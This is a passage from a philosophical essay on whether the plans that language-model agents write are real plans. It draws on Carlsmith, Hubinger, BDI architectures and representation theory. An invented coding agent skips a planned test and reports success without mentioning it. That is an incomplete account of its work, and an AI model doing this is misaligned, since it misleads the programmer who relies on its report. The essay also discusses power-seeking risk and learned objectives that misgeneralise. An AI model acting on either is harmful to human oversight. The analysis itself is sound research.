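# Are the plans that language-model agents write down plans in the sense that matters? Reasoning text, task lists and memory files as represented plans

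## What language-model agents write down before and while they act

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries them out. Most agents write as they work. Before acting, an agent may write out its reasoning, draw up a task list, or save notes in a file for later. Much of this text has the form of a plan, in that it lists steps in order.

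It is harder to tell whether such text is a plan in any deeper sense. Several accounts of agency count a system as a planner only if an explicit plan guides what it does. Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI also often depend on planning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, for example, concerns systems that make and execute plans based on models of the world. A readable to-do list could be a plan that guides the agent, but it could also be the agent's working memory or a progress display for the user, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the software runs.

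### How an agent runs

An agent has two main parts. The *model* is the trained neural network, which takes in text and produces the next piece of text. The *scaffold*, which engineers often call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It feeds the model text, runs the commands the model outputs and stores its files. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) equates an agentic language model with a language model plus a harness.

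The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One run of the network, a *forward pass*, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. All the text that the model can read at a given step is its *context*. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, compares the context to a "working memory". On some Claude models, the context can hold a million tokens.

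Take an invented case. A programmer asks a coding agent to repair a date parser, a function that turns dates as people type them into a standard form. The parser is failing some of its tests. The agent then goes through a cycle:

1. The scaffold assembles the context from the designers' instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any rules that belong to the project, and the programmer's request.
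2. The model writes. It may produce some *reasoning text* (also called chain of thought) first. It then produces either a message to the user or a *tool call*, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a command and its inputs.
3. If there is a tool call, the scaffold executes it. Here it runs the tests.
4. The scaffold appends the call and its result to the context and gives the lengthened context back to the model.
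5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other companies' products work in much the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the scaffold of the company's Copilot agent as "purely mechanical". The model requests a tool, and the software runs it and calls the model again, with no hidden extra calls for planning. Anthropic's guide to the loop behind its agent Claude Code gives a worked example that is similar to the date parser and contains no written plan. The agent runs a project's tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success.

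Nothing in the cycle changes the model. Training fixed the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text, before the run began, and they stay the same from the first step to the last. In symbols, let cₜ be the context at step t and θ the weights. The model produces an output yₜ with probability p(yₜ | cₜ; θ), the scaffold executes it and obtains a result oₜ, and the next context is the old one with both additions:

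cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, yₜ, oₜ)

The symbol θ has no subscript t because the model's weights don't change between steps. Anything from step t that affects the model's behaviour at step t+1 therefore has to reach it through the context. An edited file is also a record of earlier steps, but the model has access to that record only when a tool returns the file's text.

Stored *activations*, the long lists of intermediate numbers that the network computes for each token during a forward pass, can also carry over from one request to the next. Bolin explains that Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, and that the server can reuse computation from the previous request wherever the new one begins with exactly the same text. The stored activations add nothing that the model could not recompute from that text, apart from rounding differences, but they contain much more than the words themselves.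 When the model writes the fourth item of a list, the network draws on the activations from the first three, which may encode things that no item states.

The alternation of reasoning and acting goes back to ReAct, a design that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a model a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternated, and the model continued the pattern. Formally, they expand the agent's usual set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all strings of language. An item from L, called a thought, adds text to the context but has no effect on the environment and returns no observation. Writing a plan is therefore one of the agent's moves, and it can affect later moves only through what the model reads afterwards.

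### Where the plans appear

Reasoning text is the least durable place for a plan. In the date-parser case, it might contain a sentence such as "run the tests first, then look at how the parser reads the month". How long that sentence is kept depends on the product. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developers' guide from the time of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which the system discards the reasoning after each step, though OpenAI advises developers to pass it back during a series of tool calls. OpenAI has since listed "persisted reasoning" among the features available with GPT-6 Astra, so its practice seems to be changing. Anthropic has already changed its practice. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, older Claude models keep reasoning text only until the agent finishes responding to the current request, while Opus 4.5 and most later models also keep the reasoning from all earlier requests.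 With an older model, if the programmer later asked for a similar repair to the time parser, the edits and messages from the first job would still be in the context, but the reasoning behind them would be gone.

Outsiders rarely see this text in full. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy for the developer's software to send back, with either no readable text or a summary written by a different model, so anyone who studies a plan in such a summary is studying a paraphrase. On its most recent models, Anthropic also checks that nobody has altered the conversation before a block of reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents this as a defence against rivals who extract a model's reasoning to train their own, but the check also makes it harder for outside researchers to change what comes before the reasoning and observe the effect. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed,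 and Anthropic warns that the model may then write significantly more tokens. This suggests that the model was using the earlier reasoning, although the warning is not experimental evidence.

Some recent Claude models also write short notes between tool calls, saying what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic classes these notes as progress updates for the person watching, separate from reasoning. So a note like "Editing the parser to fix the month order" may state the next step correctly and still have been written for that person's benefit.

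A *task list* has more structure. Codex includes a tool named `update_plan`, which the model calls with a plan and an optional explanation. Claude Code has had similar tools, with which the model moves each item from "pending" to "in progress" to "completed", or deletes it. These tools change only the list, not the code under repair, and the list then appears in the context and often on the user's screen. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Todo Lists*, described the list as a way to organise the agent's tasks and keep users informed, and treated the list tool as the default.

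Anthropic now supplies the task-list tools by default only for models up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and explains that newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". It recommends turning the tools on only where a developer's own application reads the list, for a log or a progress display. This is a problem for any theory of machine planning based on the list. If a newer model completes a four-step repair without one, its plan is either in the reasoning text or not written down anywhere. Older models may still have depended on their lists, even if their successors don't need them.

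A plan in the context lasts only as long as the context, which long jobs fill up. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the system replaces the older part of the conversation with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the scaffold replaced the history with a summary the model wrote. The current version uses a list of items, including an encrypted item that Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Nobody outside OpenAI can read that item to check whether it preserves a plan. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose specific instructions from early in a session, and tells developers to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, a file the scaffold inserts into every request.

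A file can also preserve a plan when an agent's context is wiped. For very long jobs, engineers at Anthropic have used *context resets*, in which the scaffold clears the whole context and starts a fresh session that continues the work from files left by the previous one. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes one arrangement in which an initial session turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a set of files, including a progress record and a feature list that marks whether each feature passes its tests. The team stored the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. If the new session continues with the right feature, it can only have identified that feature from the files and the state of the code, since it has no access to the old context. The initial case that a written plan guides what the agent does is therefore stronger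 here than in the other places where plans appear.

Written plans that outlast a single exchange are older than coding agents. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. Each character had a "memory stream", a stored record in plain English of what it had observed, concluded and planned. The model outlined a character's day, then broke it into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The scaffold saved these plans in the stream and, during the day, prompted the model to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react to something new. Designs like this have encouraged some philosophers to say that an agent's beliefs, desires and plans are in its files.

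Sometimes the people who build the scaffold write part of the plan themselves. An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for producing whole applications used the prompt to instruct the coding agent to work on one feature at a time and to assess its own work at the end of each stage before handing it on. GitHub's scaffold can add an instruction during a run. If the model stops in unattended mode without declaring the task complete, the scaffold adds a message that includes the words "If you were planning, stop planning and start implementing." The model receives this message as though the user had sent it.

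The same Anthropic system also passed a plan from one agent to another. A *planner* expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a *generator* built the application from it. The engineer told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, out of concern that an early mistake would affect everything built on it. From a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games, the planner produced a specification with 16 features in ten stages. Before each stage, the generator and a third agent, the *evaluator*, agreed on what would count as finished by writing and reading files. When the engineer tried leaving out the planner, the generator began building without a specification and produced an application with fewer features. This comparison comes from one engineer and a modest number of runs, but it suggests that the specification had an effect.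 In the first version of the system, the engineer used a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the runs, so the planner and generator had the same weights but worked from different contexts.

### The date parser

Suppose the agent in the invented case has a list tool, and that the project's rules require it to run the tests before changing any code. After a paragraph of reasoning text, the model calls the tool and writes:

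1. Run the tests and note which ones fail.
2. Read the parser and find the cause.
3. Add a test for dates with two-digit years.
4. Rewrite the pattern that recognises dates.

The model runs the tests. Two of twelve fail, both on dates like 03/04/2026, which the parser reads as 4 March when the project expects 3 April. It opens the parser's file and finds nothing wrong with the pattern, but the code tries the month-first format before the day-first one. The model then calls the list tool again and replaces item four with "Try the day-first format before the month-first format". It makes that edit, reruns the tests, sees all twelve pass and tells the programmer that the parser works. It never adds the test for two-digit years, and it doesn't mention the omission in its reasoning text or its final message. Item three is still marked "pending" when the run ends.

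The list may be a represented plan, because it names future actions in order and the model could read it at every step. Few candidates for a stored plan have both features. But a system can store a sentence about what it will do without that sentence functioning as a plan, and the unexplained "pending" beside item three gives some reason to wonder whether that is the case here.

This example doesn't establish whether the list guided the agent's actions. The agent carried out items one and two, but it might have done so without a list, since nearly any competent repair starts by running the tests and reading the code. It revised item four before making the edit, which is consistent with the list guiding the work, but equally consistent with the model choosing the edit while reading the file and then updating the list to match.

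It is also unclear whose plan this is. The model wrote the list, the scaffold stored it and put it back in the model's context, and whoever set up the project supplied the rule behind item one. If the scaffold had saved the list to a file and cleared the context after item two, a new session would have taken over two remaining steps that it had not written.

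## What it takes for a system to plan: behavioural and architectural criteria

Whether the date-parser agent was planning depends partly on the test used. A *behavioural criterion* concerns only what a system does, or would do, in various circumstances. The agent does fairly well here, since it adapted its repair to what it found in the code and would probably have tried another fix if the first had failed. An *architectural criterion* requires certain parts or processes inside the system, such as a stored plan that the system consults, and a system that lacks them fails the test even if it behaves sensibly.

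Researchers have applied both kinds of test to the same type of agent. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network was "model-free", meaning it learned from rewards and had no separate component for simulating what a move would do. Many definitions of planning in this field require explicit look-ahead with such a component, but Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They looked for three signs: coping with new layouts, learning from little data, and doing better with more time to compute. The network solved 99% of test levels, against 84% for a design with a built-in simulator, and it solved considerably more when given extra time to compute before its first move. They also asked how to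 classify a network that had learned to copy an explicit planner almost perfectly. A definition based on mechanism would exclude the copy, however much foresight it showed.

But planning-like behaviour can have other causes, such as a large stock of learned rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a network of the same design. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's activations where the agent would later step and which way it would push each box. The probes did much better than classifiers given only the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out much of its route.

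Bush and colleagues then altered the activations in levels that had a short route and a long one, adding the pattern that the probes associated with the long route. The agent took that route in 90 to 99% of trials when the pattern concerned its own path and 56 to 81% when it concerned a box's path, depending on the layer of the network. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 4 to 34%. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it is mostly examples in which a decoded route turns out to be blocked and the network replaces it.

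This type of agent therefore cannot plan under a definition that requires an explicit simulator, although it does plan by the behavioural test. It also passes Bush and colleagues' test, but nobody could have got the evidence for that by watching it play. Conversely, a program that searches thousands of stored plans using a badly mistaken model of the world would meet most architectural criteria and might still act no better than chance.

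### Carlsmith's account

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says a system does *agentic planning* when it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, and bases those plans on internal models of how the world works. Carlsmith's report examines the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity, and he wants the definition to pick out the kind of thinking to which that argument applies.

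The paradigm is human. Someone plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then does so. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is more like a reflex. Carlsmith splits the travel-planning kind of thought into two parts:

(a) using a world model that represents how actions cause outcomes,

(b) to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

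If W(a) is the outcome that the world model predicts for an action a, and S is an outcome's score on the criteria, the system picks an action for which S(W(a)) is high, though not necessarily the highest possible. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it helps to think of a planner as maximising expected utility, or that a planner plans in every situation.

Carlsmith thinks we can leave open the disputed question of whether humans "actually" do anything like (a) and (b), because what matters is that humans do something close enough for (a) and (b) to be useful in predicting them. He applies the same standard to machines, and does not impose "any specific constraints on the cognitive algorithms or forms of representation" that a planner uses. He does describe planners as really using world models to choose plans, but only because any difference between doing this and behaving exactly as if they did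 would, by hypothesis, not affect prediction. His account is therefore very nearly a behavioural criterion, despite its mental vocabulary.

Impressive behaviour still isn't enough to meet the criterion. Carlsmith accepts AlphaZero and MuZero, two DeepMind game-playing programs that search through possible moves, and rejects thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which follows complex and flexible strategies over long periods in the video game StarCraft, because it isn't clear whether it does something close enough to representing long-term consequences and acting in light of them. This caution makes sense if the criterion covers what a system *would* do. A few thousand games show only a small part of that, and a system of trained habits could match a planner in all of them and then fail in a position where the habits don't fit.

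Carlsmith imagines a system like GPT-3, an early large language model, completing a prompt that introduces "an excellent business plan". On Carlsmith's account, a system that "merely generates plans" in this way doesn't qualify, unless it produces the text in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. It doesn't qualify because the plan, however good, doesn't affect what the system does.

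In an essay of 2025, Carlsmith turned this ruling into separate requirements. An AI that seeks power in the way the argument describes needs, among other things:

- *agentic planning* as a capability, which means that it can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and execute them;
- *planning-driven behaviour*, which means that this process is what drives its behaviour in the case at hand;
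- *adequate execution coherence*, which means that its later behaviour is consistent enough for the chosen plan to get carried out.

The further requirement that the search include plans for "going rogue" concerns whether the plans are dangerous more than whether the system plans. The business plan example also illustrates the gap between capability and behaviour. A language model may write a decent business plan, but it doesn't choose the words by predicting their effects and comparing them with those of the alternatives. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the same material, Carlsmith adds that the ability to plan may exist "somewhere in the model" without contributing to a given output. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't go illustrates a lack of execution coherence.

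Carlsmith also believes that existing AI agents satisfy all three requirements, "at least in weak forms", but he says this in a footnote and cites no experiment. Separately, the main text argues that we should expect these properties because companies are trying to build systems that have them. Someone who asks an AI to complete a week-long coding project wants a system that can work out what to do, let that govern its work, and stick to it.

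### Stricter criteria

Other writers reject behavioural criteria. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo objects that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so fitting one to a system does little to predict what it will do next. Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends, can help, but Ngo thinks this yields predictions only when one already has a fair idea of what the goals are. Nobody has that background knowledge about a network with a trillion parameters. Ngo therefore prefers "cognitive" definitions, which are based on the structure of a system's thinking.

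The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. This includes planning algorithms but excludes a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle only because a person searched for a shape that would do this.

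On this definition, two systems with identical behaviour can differ in whether they are optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from its *behavioural objective*, which an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving exactly as it does. Carlsmith expressly rejects the stricter requirement, stating that a planner's objectives need not be an explicitly represented function. Ngo also doubts it, and asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If the answer is "nothing", the definition excludes humans, who everyone agrees can plan.

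Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective but not a lasting plan. Lasting plans are central to an older engineering tradition, *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architectures, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions have a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) give a practical argument for building intentions into a machine, using a system that sequences aircraft for landing while the wind keeps changing. If the system recalculates everything after each change, conditions may change again before it finishes, but if it carries out its first decision to the end, that decision may be out of date. Rao and Georgeff conclude that the system needs a component of its state, which they call its intentions, to store the chosen course of action, and that it should reconsider that choice only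 when something significant happens. They allow that it could recompute its desires each time instead of storing them, so on their view storing the plan matters more than storing the objective.

A BDI program runs in a loop. It reads new events, generates options, selects some of them, adds these to its intentions and carries out an action if one is due. It then collects further events and drops any intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. The options come from a *plan library*, in which each plan has a triggering event, a precondition for running it, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. The program puts each plan it adopts on a *stack*, a list in which the latest addition runs first. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, a subgoal leads the program to add another plan to the same stack, while an outside event can start a new one. An engineer can inspect the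 stacks at any moment to see which plans the program has adopted.

This is a very clear case of a machine guided by a stored plan, although Rao and Georgeff describe the stack as representing intentions "implicitly". The plans on the stack are explicit, but none of them states that the program intends to carry it out. An unused plan in the library is only something the program could do. It counts as an intention once it is on the stack, because the loop executes whatever is there.

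The program also needn't have devised its plans. *Planning in BDI Agents*, another survey, notes that BDI languages have often relied on ready-made plan libraries, which are fast but limit an agent's autonomy. Rao and Georgeff's example is OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in the 1990s. An aircraft can meet its landing time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the plans in OASIS included only the most fuel-efficient paths, so people had done part of the comparing before the program ran. The part of OASIS that sequenced arrivals did compute the best order itself. It then kept to that order until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recompute the order.

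### Four conditions

These accounts demand different things, and it helps to keep their demands apart. Between them they yield four conditions that a candidate plan might meet:

1. *Explicitness.* The plan is a distinct state that carries its content in a form the system can use without first having to work that content out.
2. *Selection.* The system selected the plan by comparing the outcomes it expected from different options.
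3. *Control.* The content of the plan controls what the system does, so that a different plan would have led to different actions.
4. *Persistence.* The plan lasts from one step to the next, and the system can revise it when circumstances change.

No author here treats all four as strictly necessary for planning.

| | Explicitness | Selection | Control | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 report | No | Yes, or a process that supports the same predictions | Yes | No; planning a single action is enough |
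| Carlsmith's 2025 essay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, long enough to carry out the plan |
| Hubinger and colleagues | For the objective, not the plan | Yes | Assumed | No |
| Rao and Georgeff | Recommended | Yes, though programmers may do part of it | Yes | Yes |
| Ngo | No | By degrees | By degrees | By degrees |

Rao and Georgeff recommend explicitness rather than require it, because they accept that a system could fit a description in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without having an identifiable data structure for each. Ngo's entries are matters of degree because he treats each of his six traits of goal-directed agents as a spectrum. Four of the traits bear on the conditions: considering many possible sequences of behaviour, judging these by their outcomes, being unified in pursuing the one that seems best, and adapting it as things change. The other two, self-awareness and concern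 for large-scale effects, have more to do with how dangerous an agent might be.

A thermostat does not plan, although it meets some of the criteria. Its temperature setting is a distinct stored state that controls when the heating comes on, lasts for months, and changes when someone turns the dial. But the setting specifies a result and no steps towards it, and the thermostat never compares one way of heating the house with another. A state must have the content of a plan before explicitness, control and persistence can qualify it as one.

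*AlphaZero* does much better. Before each move in chess, it explores possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Its search tree represents sequences of moves explicitly, it selects among them by their expected outcomes, and the result determines what it plays. It is weakest on persistence. After the opponent replies, AlphaZero searches again, and though it may reuse part of the old tree, it isn't committed to the line it favoured a move ago. Rao and Georgeff would see this as constant reconsideration, which is workable in chess because the board doesn't change during the search. So a system can be a paradigm planner by Carlsmith's criteria without having a lasting plan.

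A *chatbot asked for a business plan* is close to the reverse. Its answer contains clear steps in order, stays in the conversation, and can be revised by the chatbot on request. If written sentences can be explicit representations, which the next section considers, the answer may well be one. But the chatbot won't open the business, so the plan controls none of its actions, except perhaps how it words later answers about the plan. As for selection, the text may compare three possible markets and recommend one, but those are options for the *customer*. Carlsmith asks whether the system chose its own output by comparing the effects of different outputs, and we can't tell that from the text alone.

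The *date-parser agent* is harder to judge. Its list may satisfy explicitness, and plausibly satisfies persistence, since it stayed in the context and the model revised it. Selection is uncertain because the list contains only one course of action, and any comparison with alternatives would have taken place in the reasoning text or the model's activations. Control is also uncertain, since the agent might have made the same repair without a list. The agent never added the test, which counts against control, and also against execution coherence if adding it was still part of the plan when the agent stopped.

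Carlsmith's account applies to the *agent*, while the explicitness condition applies to a particular *state*, such as the list. On Carlsmith's account, it is reasonable to say that the agent plans, because we can predict most of what it does by assuming that it wants passing tests and understands roughly how code changes affect them. This would be just as true if it had never written a list. The agent could therefore be a planner even if its list were only a progress display. Someone who requires an explicit plan would then have to find one elsewhere or conclude that the agent doesn't plan.

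### Whether a risk argument needs an explicit plan

Carlsmith's argument about risk relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, are useful for a very wide range of goals. If a system selects actions by their predicted outcomes, and its world model is good enough to represent how useful power would be, then some of the actions that score well will give it more power. Without selection, and similarly without control, there is no reason to expect the system's actions to track the usefulness of power. The inference works equally well whether the plan is a sentence, a branch of a search tree or a pattern of activations. Carlsmith allows that someone might restate the argument without any concept of agency, in terms of how systems generalise from their training, though he thinks it is strongest when it includes agentic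 planning.

A defender of stricter criteria can reply that predicting a system's behaviour well depends on knowing how it works internally. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent trying to reach the door would behave just like one trying to reach something red. They would behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. If the agent searches for ways to satisfy an internal objective, that objective predicts its behaviour in new surroundings better than the one its trainers intended. Dangerous situations are likely to be new, since nobody can safely test what an AI will do when it first has a real opportunity to seize power.

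This is a good reason to study a system's internals, but a weaker reason to make explicitness part of the definition of a planner. Two systems that would act alike in every circumstance pose the same risk, whatever is inside them. Internal structure matters because no one can observe every circumstance, and it provides evidence about behaviour not yet seen. The reply also supports looking for an explicit *objective*, which is different from an explicit plan. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives they worry about.

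Examining a system's internals may not settle what its objective is, either. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both behavioural and internal approaches. One behavioural measure scores a system by how well its actions fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so even aimless wandering fits the hypothesis. The measure gives the mouse a score of zero, but they point out that zero is also the highest score available in this case. Both approaches also have trouble telling a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. Reading a network's activations doesn't remove that difficulty, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that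 goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any score reflects how well a chosen formal description fits the system. This is a bigger problem for Hubinger and colleagues, who need a fact about which objective the system is using, than for Carlsmith, who needs only a description that predicts well.

The better argument for explicit plans is that they make oversight easier. Rao and Georgeff recommend identifiable data structures because these help a system communicate with people and make it easier to build, maintain and verify. A person can read an explicit plan and object to it before the system acts, which is much harder with a plan spread across millions of activations. But objecting to the plan by changing it only works if the plan controls what the system does. The programmer can prevent a bad edit by deleting item four from the date-parser agent's list if the agent works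 from that list. If the list only reports what the agent is going to do, the agent will make the edit even after the item is deleted.

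## When a written sentence is an explicit representation of a plan

To a programmer watching the screen, the date-parser agent's list looks as explicit as a plan could be. It sets out numbered steps in plain English, and the agent appears to work from it. That impression rests on a simple argument:

1. The list is a distinct, stored, readable state with the content of a plan.
2. The system consults the list when it decides what to do.
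3. If a system consults a distinct, stored, readable state with the content of a plan, it has an explicitly represented plan.
4. Therefore, the system has an explicitly represented plan.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise or find a word whose meaning shifts. "Readable" and "consults" both look suspicious. "Readable" might mean readable by the programmer or usable by the system. "Consults" is unclear for a language model, because each forward pass takes in the whole context, including words that make no difference to the output.

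### Explicit for whom?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is explicit when a system can use it immediately. On this account, explicitness depends on the user as well as the representation, and it decreases as the user needs more computation to extract the information. The numeral "5" gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, unless the user has memorised the powers of five. Even a sentence in a language the reader knows may not be explicit to them. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence about officers whom other officers police, but few English speakers understand it without working it out. Similarly, tsvibt (2023) writes on the Alignment Forum that someone may be able to define every term in a mathematical expression and still not really know what it means.

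The programmer's ability to read the list therefore doesn't make it explicit for the agent. The encrypted item in a compacted Codex conversation is unreadable to outsiders, but it may contain a plan the model can use immediately. Conversely, if a scaffold shows a list on the user's screen but leaves it out of the model's context, the model can't use it.

For most steps, plain English is a good format for a language model, which was trained on so much of it. Kirsh's standard also fits these models well, because a forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the model can do on a sentence before it produces the next token. Given "Read the parser and find the cause", the model can plausibly go straight to a tool call that opens the file. "Make the changes the reviewer asked for, except those the maintainer turned down" is equally clear English, but the model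 would have to find the review and compare two sets of comments before it had any steps to carry out. So explicitness can vary from item to item. An item can also be explicit at one level of detail but not at a finer one. For example, "Rewrite the pattern that recognises dates" makes the type of edit explicit, but not the edit itself.

Writing can make a plan more explicit. Kirsh (2010) argues that, besides saving memory, notes and diagrams give people lasting things to refer to and make it easier to work out further information in explicit form. A model that has written "Add a test for dates with two-digit years" can use those words to work out which dates to test, even if it had no plan that definite before it wrote them.

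A different problem arises when a system acts as though it had a plan that it doesn't store. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) sets out and defends Dennett's distinction between three styles of representation. An *explicit* representation is a physical item in a system that the system can interpret and use. A system represents *implicitly* whatever its explicit representations logically imply. If it stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. *Tacit* representation consists in how the system works. A pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules.

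Dennett's best-known example is a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program had that content. Dennett used the example against Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives Fodor's reply that a system has to represent a rule explicitly only if consulting the rule helps cause its behavior. The chess program never consults a rule about its queen, so Fodor's theory doesn't require it to store one.

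Systems can contain a good deal of information without stating it explicitly. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes a fault-diagnosis program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. The fact that it is checking the capacitors therefore carries the information that the power supply works, though its memory contains no statement of this. Similarly, a scaffold that blocks edits until the tests have run enforces an order of work without storing any sentence about that order.

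Suppose someone adds a line of code to the chess program that prints "I should get my queen out early" at the start of each game. The sentence is an accurate forecast, but the program never reads it, and the queen comes out for the same reasons as before. The first item on the date-parser list could likewise be an accurate forecast that has no effect, since the agent might have run the tests anyway. Premise 2 requires the sentence itself to be among the causes of what the agent does next.

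### Whose meaning?

A sentence has to do more than affect later tokens to count as a representation of a plan. A blank line in the context can affect the next token, and nobody would call it a plan. The philosopher William Ramsey complains that researchers now apply the word "representation" to almost any state between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's remark that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If the word is to explain anything, a representation must play a role that other causes don't.

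Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables the system to behave robustly towards the feature; and the state has a role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. In Yetman's example, someone who uses a map of Toronto to find a street is using what the map represents, but the position of the streets makes no difference when the map is used to mop up spilled milk.

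The information condition is easy to meet. Let R be the text of a plan and A the actions that follow. Their mutual information is

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possibilities. If knowing the plan narrows down what the agent is likely to do, I(R; A) is greater than zero. The date-parser list would almost certainly pass, but so would a mere progress display, because the programmer's request and the model's habits affect both the list and the actions. The other conditions have to separate a plan from a display.

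Yetman's conditions also need some adjustment for plans, because they cover only representations that are supposed to fit the world, as beliefs are. With a plan, the actions are supposed to fit the representation. The agent did not carry out item three, "Add a test for dates with two-digit years". That makes the item wrong if the list was a forecast, but if the list was a plan, the failure was the agent's and there was nothing wrong with the item.

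The list's meaning in English isn't enough to show that it represents the agent's plan, because that meaning depends on English readers and would be the same if a random generator had produced the four sentences. On some theories of representation, however, the system helps determine content. Spitzer adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a representation must carry information and also have the *function* of carrying it, which it can get from design, learning or natural selection. A task-list tool has such a function by design, since its makers intended it to organise the agent's work. But the agent may not use the list that way, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery has the function of detecting smoke but can't detect it.

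A better reply looks at how the agent's behaviour depends on the words. Suppose changing "day-first" to "month-first" in the revised item four reverses the edit, while rewording the item without changing its meaning does not change the edit. If this pattern holds over many items and changes, the agent is using the sentences as one would expect from their English meaning. The sceptic could still object that the sentences originally got their meaning from human speakers, but so did the words on a person's shopping list.

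Reading the list can't establish this pattern, for the same reason that decoding a network's activations can't establish what the network uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that language models have internal representations, meaning activations and not the text the models write. One of its examples is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might work out the board from traces of the move history, even if the model never did. To find out whether the model uses the board, researchers therefore have to alter the activations as well, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) draws the same distinction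 between information that an observer can decode and information that the model relies on. A programmer might likewise find a plan in the agent's list even if the agent doesn't use the list as one.

### Text that helps without its meaning

Some models benefit from text whose ordinary meaning they don't use. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to write rows of dots where reasoning would normally go. With the dots, the models could solve two artificial problems that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately, though they needed special training to use the dots this way. The dots don't state any steps, so the benefit presumably came from the extra computation the network could do while processing them.

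Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried text that does have a meaning, but the wrong one. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored, and next explores the square n with the lowest value of

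f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

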